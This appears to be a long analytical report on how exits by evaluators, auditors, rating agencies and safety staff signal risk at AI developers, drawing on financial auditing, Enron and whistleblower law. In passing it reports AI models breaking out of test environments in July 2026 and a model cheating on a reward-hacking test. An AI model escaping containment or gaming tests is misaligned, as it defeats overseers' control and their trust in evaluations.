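### The evaluator who isn't invited back

A listed company must report losing its financial auditor, but an evaluator can stop working with an AI developer without anyone announcing it. Audits and insurance policies run for a year and are normally renewed, so a non-renewal stands out. Most evaluations cover one model and end with the report, so if the developer doesn't ask the evaluator back before its next launch, the relationship can end without anyone cancelling a contract.

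Outsiders often can't tell who was working with a developer to begin with. Brundage and colleagues write that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them. If DeepMind replaced all of them, its published documents might not change.

Published lists of evaluations can make it look as if an evaluator has stopped working with a developer when it hasn't. METR's *Evaluation reports* marks each evaluation as done either in partnership with the developer or without the company's involvement. As of November 2025, the list showed no partnership on an Anthropic model after Claude 3.7 in April, although Anthropic had released several models since. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, which arguably gave METR closer access than another round of tests would have. By September 2026, METR had again evaluated an Anthropic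 model in partnership, Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Evaluators are small, so they often have ordinary reasons to miss a launch. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, so either might skip one because it is busy. Suppose an evaluator is missing from 30% of launches of safe models and 50% of launches of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so if 5% of models are dangerous, the evaluator's absence raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 8%. The 50% is a guess and probably too high, because a developer that wanted to hide a problem could invite the evaluator and give it too little time.

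An evaluator's return may not be very reassuring either. If it walked out, it would lose access to unreleased models, and that access may be the reason it exists. If it stays and misses a danger, it risks embarrassment but seldom a lawsuit. Leaving may therefore hurt it more than staying, even when the developer is dangerous. An evaluator in that position, like an auditor with too much to lose, would stay whatever it found. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators who need future access face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize it.

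An evaluator shut out by a developer can still test whatever the public can use, as METR did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it can't warn anyone before launch or test models that the developer uses only internally.

### What frontier AI auditing would change

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, and his co-authors propose replacing today's voluntary tests with audits of a developer's overall safety and security, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo and an AI insurer, which would gain customers from the plan, but these co-authors have also seen the current system's faults firsthand.

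The plan sets out four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test models, read some documents, mostly trust the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, read decision records | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Examine any area of concern, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
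| 4 | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want every leading developer to reach level 1 now and the most advanced to reach level 2 soon. They consider level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible today.

These levels affect how to interpret an exit. A three-week engagement is supposed to end, so outsiders learn nothing when it does. If an auditor with a multi-year contract left in the second year, outsiders would have reason to ask why, as they do when a company changes its financial auditor late in the year.

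Several of the other proposals would also make an auditor's departure easier to see. A public tracker would name each developer's lead auditor, so readers could see when the auditor changed. Certificates would lapse or drop a level when a developer changed its systems, so it could not keep displaying a departed auditor's approval. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume the missing evidence was unfavourable (an "adverse inference") and list in its report what it had not been allowed to examine. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

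Two proposals would change the auditor's incentives. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit, for example through insurers or a fund run by a regulator. Auditors would then lose less income by leaving a client. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would make it riskier to stay with a dangerous client. Together, these changes could make an evaluator's exit more informative.

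The small number of AI developers would make it hard for auditors to be financially independent. Financial auditing rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. They also warn that auditors have little money compared with the companies they examine and might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Such a refusal would be a useful warning, but it would leave the most dangerous models without an outside check. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

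The plan also does not by itself make audits compulsory. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring them when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Until a customer or regulator requires an audit, a developer that dislikes its auditor's questions can choose to have no auditor.

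## Do rating downgrades come early enough to warn?

When rating agencies lose confidence in a company, they usually lower its rating and publish a reason rather than stop rating it. This is closer to what Hirschman called voice than to exit, so a downgrade should be easier to interpret than an evaluator's unexplained absence. But credit ratings concern only whether a borrower will repay its debts. The nearest equivalents for unsafe AI systems are the safety grades that two non-profit groups publish, which are based on much less information.

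### What an agency sees and who pays it

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade borrowers on scales that run from AAA down to default. Ratings of BBB- and above (Baa3 at Moody's) are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Their analysts read the published accounts, meet managers, and may see forecasts and planned deals that aren't public.

The company that wants the rating usually pays for it. Sean Egan, whose small agency Egan-Jones charged investors instead, told CFO that this was the root of the industry's problems and compared larger rivals to "thugs". Egan had an interest in saying so, but academics have found a similar pattern. According to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most*, researchers at three US universities studied debt that Moody's rated A over 30 years. No country with that rating defaulted, but 1.8% of corporate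 bonds and 27.2% of securities backed by mortgages and other loans did. Countries and cities also paid about half as much in fees as issuers of riskier debt. Higher fees may have bought higher ratings, though mortgage securities were also newer and harder to judge.

Agencies are also slow to downgrade because many of their users want stable ratings. Some funds can hold only investment-grade debt, so a downgrade below that level that was reversed three months later would make them sell and then buy back. A downgrade may also raise the interest rate on a loan or trigger early repayment, depending on the contract. Agencies therefore try not to react to one bad quarter and wait until they think the damage will last. This avoids false alarms but shortens the lead time.

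### Enron

Enron, a US energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Pellecchia (2002) testified that Fitch had rated it BBB+ from 1993 until the last quarter of 2001, and that over 60% of the companies in the same Fitch group had higher ratings. Fitch had therefore considered Enron neither an especially strong borrower nor a dangerous one.

| Date in 2001 | Event | Moody's and S&P ratings |
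|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Enron reports a quarterly loss of $618 million | Investment grade |
| November 8 | Enron admits overstating its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997, and its shares fall to $8.41 | Investment grade |
| November 28 | Shares trade at just over a dollar | Junk |
| December 2 | Enron files for bankruptcy | |

Enron's junk rating came only four days before its bankruptcy. Anyone watching the share price had known for weeks that the company was in trouble. An S&P analyst had nevertheless expressed "a great deal of confidence there are no more surprises to come", according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*.

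The agencies blamed Enron for withholding information, including the existence of three of its partnerships (Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them*). That is a fair excuse for missing the fraud in 2000 but a poor one for waiting until November 28, by which time Enron had admitted that its accounts were false. According to a later Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate committee concluded that the agencies "failed to detect Enron's problems" or did not take them seriously enough.

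The agencies also knew that a downgrade could cause Enron to collapse. A cut to junk would trigger $3.9 billion of obligations, and Enron's last hope was a merger with its rival Dynegy. *Why Credit Agencies Didn't Switch Off Enron* (Zuckerman and Sapsford, 2001) reports that Enron, Dynegy and their bankers repeatedly lobbied the agencies to hold off. Dynegy abandoned the merger on the day of the downgrade. As with Greensill's insurers, the warning helped cause the collapse, and fear of that outcome was a reason to delay the downgrade.

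### Do investor-paid agencies move first?

If issuers' fees make agencies slow, an agency that investors pay should be quicker. Most tests of this compare Egan-Jones with S&P. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once. Someone following Egan-Jones would therefore tend to see a company's decline in stages and get a first warning earlier than from one large cut.

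Egan-Jones also publishes a page of excerpts from favourable research, *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*. According to one excerpt, from a 2013 paper by Andreas Milidonis, share prices kept falling after Egan-Jones downgrades but not after downgrades by Fitch and S&P. If so, Egan-Jones downgrades contained news that investors had not fully absorbed. But a company choosing excerpts about itself will leave out the unflattering ones, and investors may have reacted slowly because they paid less attention to a small agency.

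Egan-Jones's speed did not make its ratings more accurate. Qin and Zhou found S&P's ratings both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Fitch and S&P both charge issuers, so the payment model can't explain the difference between them. An agency that changes its ratings often will also give more warnings about companies that recover.

Competition from an investor-paid agency seems to improve other agencies' ratings. After Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of it responded more to changes in its credit risk, and markets reacted more strongly when S&P changed them (CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014)). Presumably S&P could have responded this quickly before, but had less to lose by being late when Egan-Jones wasn't covering the same company.

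### How often a downgrade comes before a default

Enron was unusual, because nearly all companies that default in a given year already have a junk rating at the start of that year, according to the agencies' yearly default studies. In S&P's long-run averages, less than 0.2% of companies rated BBB default within a year, compared with about 3% of those rated B and roughly 25% of those rated CCC or lower.

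A company that S&P cuts from B to CCC goes from about a 3% chance of defaulting within a year to about 25%. An auditor's exit would need a likelihood ratio of about 11 to justify the same increase, but the measured ratio for auditor changes before a restatement is only 2.8.

This comparison makes the agencies look better at warning than they are. Much of what moves a company to CCC is already public, such as falling sales or a missed payment, so an agency that waited for bad news before downgrading would still score well on this test. A forecaster who has already read the company's accounts and checked its share price should change their estimate much less than the rating suggests.

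### Shopping for a rating, and losing one

A company can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that offers the highest rating. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is independently equally likely to rate a company one step too high or one step too low, so a single agency's errors average to zero. If the company picks the better of two opinions, the published rating is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so it is half a step too high on average. With three agencies, it is three-quarters of a step too high on average.

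Agencies may also compete by being lenient. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* discusses Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings became worse at predicting default in industries where Fitch gained market share. The paper also compares S&P's ratings with Egan-Jones's and finds that where S&P's are more favourable, some companies borrow from banks and similar lenders instead of selling bonds. Investors who suspect that ratings are inflated charge all bond issuers more, which drives away sound borrowers who can prove their quality to a bank.

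The worst part of rating shopping for outsiders looking for warnings is that the harshest opinion may never become public. An agency that a company turns down after a poor preliminary rating is in effect shut out, much like an evaluator that a developer doesn't invite back.

A withdrawal is the only rating action that counts as an exit. Agencies withdraw ratings when a company repays its debt, merges or stops paying for the service, and none of these means trouble. A withdrawal because the company stopped supplying information is much more worrying. The stated reason matters more than it does when an auditor or director leaves, because the agency gives it rather than the company. But a company that expects a downgrade can ask for a withdrawal first, so outsiders should check whether the agency had already warned that a downgrade was likely.

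### Credit ratings and AI developers

Most of the credit ratings relevant to AI developers belong to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking ratings in autumn 2026, and the ratings that cover Google DeepMind and Meta are for much larger businesses. But agencies rate many of the companies that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent computing power to developers.

Suppose a builder borrows $10 billion for a data centre and leases all of it to one AI developer for 15 years. The builder can repay only if the developer keeps paying rent, so a rating agency will want to read the lease and judge the developer's finances. A downgrade of the builder could reveal doubts about a developer that has no rating of its own, but it could equally reflect late construction, higher interest rates or the builder's other debts. If agencies downgraded several builders that depended on the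 same developer but not their competitors, the developer would be the most likely cause.

Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power make rating downgrades worth watching, but only as a warning of financial trouble. Downgrades could even mislead someone worried about safety, because a developer that shelves a model after bad test results, as OpenAI did in September 2026, gives up revenue, and a rating agency would count that against the developer.

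### How two groups grade safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and whistleblower protection. Most of the evidence is public, including developers' own documents, benchmark results and press reports, and the institute also sends the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades.

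SaferAI, another non-profit, assesses only each company's safety framework, the document that sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

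| Developer | Institute, December 2025 | Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | not scored |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | not scored |
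| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | not scored |

The December figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses a scale from 0 to 4.3. OpenAI's downgrade from C+ to C is almost meaningless, because its score fell by 0.03 and happened to cross a grade boundary.

Anthropic's steady grade does not reflect an important change in its safety policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the changes in the policy's most significant update yet. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, because the new document was also the most detailed. SaferAI's 34% is for the old policy. Anyone watching only the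 grades would have missed the change, although it was public and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was mainly about the weakening of pledges across the industry.

Both graders have interests of their own, though neither depends on issuers' fees as credit agencies do. The institute gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause it campaigns for. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ratings with 24%. SaferAI disclosed its role, but accountants are not allowed to audit books they helped prepare.

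### Why xAI was downgraded

Among companies in both editions, xAI had the most striking fall, from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers criticized it for gaps in its testing, the lack of anyone with clear authority to stop a release, and the use of its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

The images were the worst of these harms, but they can't explain the downgrade, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December. Its biggest falls were from C to D in information sharing and from D to F in governance, which together made up about three-quarters of the grade-point drop across the six areas. For the first time since the index began, xAI also didn't return the survey, and taking part is one of the indicators under information sharing. So the downgrade mostly reflects xAI becoming less open and less accountable. The SpaceX takeover could explain the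 missing response just as easily as xAI having something to hide.

The earlier downgrade was better timed. The institute graded xAI's current harms D+ in the summer 2025 edition of its index and F that December, weeks before the flood of sexual images from Grok became a scandal. But that area of the index covers harms already on record, so although the F was a reason to expect more trouble from xAI, it uncovered nothing new.

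### Can a grade reveal what a company hides?

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. SaferAI concedes that a company with strong private safeguards and a vague framework could score below one with weak safeguards and a well-written framework. The two organizations' grades therefore can't work like credit ratings, because credit analysts have seen some confidential figures.

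The raters respond that refusing to disclose is itself informative. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria they believe companies should document publicly, so they treat a missing commitment as a fault whatever the company does in private. The institute similarly marks companies down for ignoring its survey.

Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling. Suppose companies' safety practices are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each company can prove its score. If outsiders assume that a silent company is average, every company above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the very worst stay silent. If a company loses the equivalent of 10 points by publishing, perhaps because competitors learn from it, the process stops at 20. A company at 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes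 or stays silent among companies that average 10. Silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer identifies the worst company.

The results appear to fit this. The four companies that did not return the 2026 survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had the four lowest scores, averaging 0.58 against 1.83 for the five that did. But the comparison is partly circular, because not returning the survey lowers a company's score. The argument also requires companies to prove their claims, and nobody checks the survey answers. Incentives to publish also differ between countries. The institute notes that Chinese companies answer mainly to regulators and have less reason than American ones to make voluntary promises.

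The survey can still reveal facts that companies had not volunteered. Cumming (2025), announcing the December grades for the institute, said the answers had given the public "critical new information". In the 2026 edition, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. Outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute told OpenAI to assess such risks earlier. Its competitors had disclosed nothing on the point and escaped that criticism, so a company can lose marks for disclosing what it could have left out.

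Managers can't disclose in a questionnaire what they don't know themselves. Reviewers criticized Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a US strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. When Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about this, he said he did not know how the system had been used (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

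The break-outs of July 2026 were a harder test, and the grades did badly. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and the two companies that disclosed break-outs the next month, OpenAI and Anthropic, were the two it had graded highest. A good grade was therefore no reason to expect fewer accidents. The disclosures don't show that higher-graded developers had more accidents, though, because a developer that tests less has fewer chances to discover that a model has escaped, and one that shares little may not report it.

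Changes in a company's documents may be more useful than the grade. Stelling and colleagues noticed that the final version of xAI's framework, published in August 2025, removed the specific limits on dangerous capabilities that the draft had set. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability. Outsiders who had kept the draft could see that xAI had dropped a limit just after crossing it.

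Testing models directly avoids relying on a company's paperwork. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for new releases, and reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs on the tracker's reward hacking test. But Gray Swan tests models after release, so its results come too late to warn of an accident inside the company before launch.

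## How can a developer hide or distort exits, and which rules counter it?

A company that expects a downgrade can ask the rating agency to withdraw its rating first. AI developers can similarly prevent an exit, keep it quiet or make it harder to interpret. Rivals and those who leave can also make a sound developer look troubled. Most of the evidence on departing staff concerns unsafe AI systems, while the evidence on auditors concerns financial trouble.

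Lawmakers and regulators have answered some of these methods.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Companies Act 2006 | A departing auditor gives its reasons to the company, its shareholders and the public register | In force |
| US "noisy withdrawal" proposal | A lawyer who quits over an uncorrected violation tells the SEC | Proposed in 2002, never adopted |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' staff report dangers to the authorities or to managers | In force since January 2026 |
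| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Workers and contractors report breaches of the Act, mainly to the authorities | Applies since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Staff and contractors report dangers to the government or their employer | A bill, in a Senate committee since May 2025 |

Under the UK rule and the noisy withdrawal proposal, an exit comes with an explanation. The other three protect people who speak up, whether or not they leave, so a developer could comply with all three and still lose its head of safety without telling the public.

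### Buying silence with equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Vox revealed these terms on May 17, and Willison (2024) quotes the passage.

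According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism.

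OpenAI also promised to drop the ban from its standard departure papers. But Quartz reported that it kept an exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company also promised not to criticize the person leaving. Senior people are the most likely to be able to negotiate such a provision, so some of the best-informed leavers may still be bound, and outsiders don't know who they are.

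The threat could keep people quiet even though OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who leave a developer are worried about its safety. If they are free to talk and 12 of them do, then 8 of the 88 silent leavers are worried, or 9%. If an agreement leaves only one willing to talk, 19 of the 99 silent leavers are worried, or 19%, which is close to the 20% among all leavers. Silence is therefore mildly reassuring only if people were free to speak.

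The agreement also made the few people who defied it, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, more believable, because it had raised the price of speaking.

OpenAI's reversal is a company policy, and it doesn't remove every source of pressure. Shares in a private company are worth only what their owners can sell them for, so a company that controls who may take part in a share sale could still reward silence without cancelling anyone's shares.

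SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent certain employees from reporting dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the report, according to the text on FindLaw. It does not bar contracts that forbid public criticism.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover former employees but would not protect public criticism. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that the bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement only after somebody had made a protected report. A developer could still put an intimidating clause in its exit papers and leave employees to guess whether it was valid. They propose copying an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting to the agency, and explicitly including equity in the compensation a whistleblower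 can win. Some of them work for AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in broad protection, but anyone can check their objections against the bill's wording.

EU law goes further. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Nobody can waive these rights by contract. However, Article 87 covers only breaches of the Act, which leaves out some dangers, and it is doubtful that a European court could do much for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

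### Dismissing the critic first

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true.

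If she had resigned over the launch, outsiders would have known that she gave up a senior job because of it. A dismissal removes that evidence and gives both sides a reason to defend themselves. A developer that expects a damaging resignation can therefore weaken the signal by dismissing the person first, although nothing public shows that OpenAI did so here. Companies have done much the same with auditors, which is one reason the words "resigned" and "dismissed" are unreliable.

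UK rules make it hard for a company to hide why its auditor left. The auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must state its reasons whenever it leaves office, even if it is fired. Auditors of other companies must do the same unless they leave at the normal end of their term or for a routine reason. The company has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. Unless a court blocks it, the statement goes on the public register. In the US, the company writes the explanation and the old auditor says only whether it agrees.

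An auditor can still write something bland, and the UK duty covers only financial auditors. Nothing like it exists for evaluators or safety managers.

For employees, the usual remedy is to make retaliatory dismissals harder to disguise. Gitau and colleagues want US law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The EU directive already puts the burden of proof on the employer, with no 90-day limit. But people who expect to be fired for poor work could file a report to protect themselves. An employer with earlier records of the poor work could rebut the claim of retaliation, but one without records would struggle to, even if the firing was justified.

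These rules help the employee more than outside observers, because a tribunal may take years to decide why a developer dismissed someone. By then, the product that person objected to may be obsolete.

### Shopping for a lenient opinion

Companies sometimes replace an auditor because they expect an unfavourable report, such as one doubting the company's survival. Regulators call this opinion shopping. Early US researchers looked for it by comparing the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found no general improvement and concluded that shopping was futile.

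*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used a better test. Suppose a company's business is collapsing. Its old auditor approved last year's accounts but now has a 90% chance of issuing a warning, while another firm would have a 60% chance. If the company switches and still gets a warning, its opinion is worse than last year's, even though switching lowered the chance of a warning.

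Lennox therefore used data on companies that kept their auditor as well as those that changed it. The method estimates how likely each company was to get an unfavourable opinion if it stayed and if it switched. Companies in the UK tended to choose the option with the lower estimated risk.

The same method gave a similar result in the US. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Companies may have waited until they could better predict the old auditor's opinion, needed time to find a compliant replacement, or wanted to leave the new firm less time to find problems. Opinion shopping is probably part of the reason late dismissals predict restatements.

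Lennox also found that audit committees were less likely to approve dismissals motivated by opinion shopping. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave, either because they resigned in protest or because managers pushed them out. A director's exit soon after a change of auditor is therefore worth more attention than either event alone.

Public notices did not prevent opinion shopping. It happened in the US, where companies had to report changes of auditor, as well as in the UK, where at the time they did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. It also continued under the tougher US rules that followed Enron, according to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*, which describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012.

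Earlier research on China found that companies could shop for a favourable audit opinion by changing the partner in charge within the same firm, so the public would see no change of firm. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found no sign of this in Spain, where successful shoppers changed firms.

An AI developer can shop for a lenient evaluator more easily than a company can shop for a lenient auditor, because it picks evaluators for each model and doesn't have to publish their conclusions. It could ask two evaluators for a preliminary view and continue with the one whose view is more favorable, as borrowers do with rating agencies. No study has measured how often developers do this.

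California has begun to regulate evaluators through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. One creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The other bill requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. These auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and their reports must list any material gaps in their access, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

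But the auditor gives that report to the client, not to the public. The register will list each auditor's qualifications and methods but not its clients. A developer could drop an auditor after a harsh draft, and neither law would require anyone to announce it.

### New titles and agreed wording

A developer can avoid a resignation by offering the person a different job. OpenAI made Josh Achiam chief futurist five months before he resigned. There is no public evidence that it did so to keep him from resigning, but anyone watching only for departures from the company would not have noticed when he stopped leading a safety team.

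Outsiders should track who holds each safety post as well as who is on the payroll. Under the UK auditor rule, the duty arises when the auditor leaves office. A rule about heads of safety would need the same trigger, or developers could avoid it by moving people to other roles in the company.

When someone leaves, the company and the leaver often both prefer a vague explanation. The company wants to avoid scandal, and the leaver wants good references and perhaps a mutual promise of silence. The stated reasons for directors' resignations are often untrue, for similar motives. A company must disclose on Form 8-K when a director resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, and the director can reply by letter. But companies almost never report such a disagreement, and the rule has little effect if neither side will admit there was a dispute.

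### Limits on what insiders may disclose

Every developer has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, so confidentiality agreements won't disappear. But the most important facts about an unsafe model are usually confidential too. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public, unless the incident also leaks personal data, harms consumers or matters to investors.

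Anyone employed under California law is protected when reporting that a developer has broken SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Since the law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, breaking a promise in one can count as a violation. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

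That danger must be catastrophic, which Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The boundary is still unclear. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he might not have qualified even though he believed the whole project was dangerous.

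The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the definition could apply in practice. If an OpenAI engineer had noticed beforehand that the test environment was weak, they would have struggled to show that the weakness threatened a catastrophe, because the break-out killed nobody. A report that OpenAI was violating its own framework would have had a better chance, if the framework promised secure testing.

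The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use a lower threshold, a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. But Gitau and colleagues warn that the bill also requires the employer to have failed to respond appropriately. A developer could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a review, to argue that the employee was not protected.

The bill also omits many evaluators. It covers a developer's own employees and independent contractors, but an evaluator's researchers work for the evaluator, which sometimes has an unpaid partnership with the developer. A researcher who saw a developer misreport test results might therefore have no claim. California's auditor law protects auditors' staff only if they report their own employer for breaking that law. The EU directive covers the most people because it includes those who work for contractors and suppliers.

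Weak penalties also limit what these laws can do. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Gitau and colleagues suggest that federal law allow fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

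SB 53's internal reporting requirement may make other exits easier to interpret. Employers must have an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Directors could previously say that nobody had told them about safety problems. Now they have probably read those summaries, so a surprise departure from the board deserves somewhat more weight as a safety warning.

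### Having nobody who could leave

A developer can most reliably prevent a third-party exit by never hiring the third party. For example, a developer that insures itself has no insurer that could drop it. OceanGate never had a classification society certify its Titan submersible, so none could withdraw its approval.

California's new laws leave this option open, since SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to engage a verification organization. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have also created systems for recognizing AI auditors. Recognition makes it easier to find a competent auditor, but if a developer chooses not to engage one, there is no auditor who could exit.

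Lawmakers have been more willing to require audits for specific harms. Another California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots that interact with minors to undergo independent child safety audits. An operator that lost its auditor would have to find another, much as a listed company does. Florida is seeking a stronger restriction on advanced models. It is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new ones without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

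Until such requirements exist, outsiders should treat a developer without an evaluator as having provided no evidence, not as having passed a test. Comparing developers by how many evaluators have left them would favour those that never let any in.

### Raids by rivals and leavers who gain from alarm

A run of exits can also make a developer look worse than it is. No public evidence shows that any AI company has hired a rival's safety staff to make the rival look troubled, but ordinary recruitment can have the same effect. If a competitor hires away five members of a ten-person safety team by tripling their pay, outsiders see the team lose half its staff in a month.

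One check is to compare the safety team's exit rate with the rest of the company's. If 30% of safety researchers and 30% of other researchers leave in the same year, rivals' offers or general discontent could explain both. If the figures are 30% and 10%, something is probably driving out safety staff in particular. Another check is where people go. Five people who join the same well-paying rival within weeks were probably recruited together, while five who leave for universities, charities or no new job probably weren't.

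Developers could use contracts to limit raids on their staff, but these would suppress honest exits too. OpenAI's 2024 message to former staff also gave up enforcing non-solicitation terms, which stop people from recruiting their old colleagues. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. The freedom to join a competitor makes departures more frequent and therefore less informative on average, but it also lets a worried researcher leave without giving up a career.

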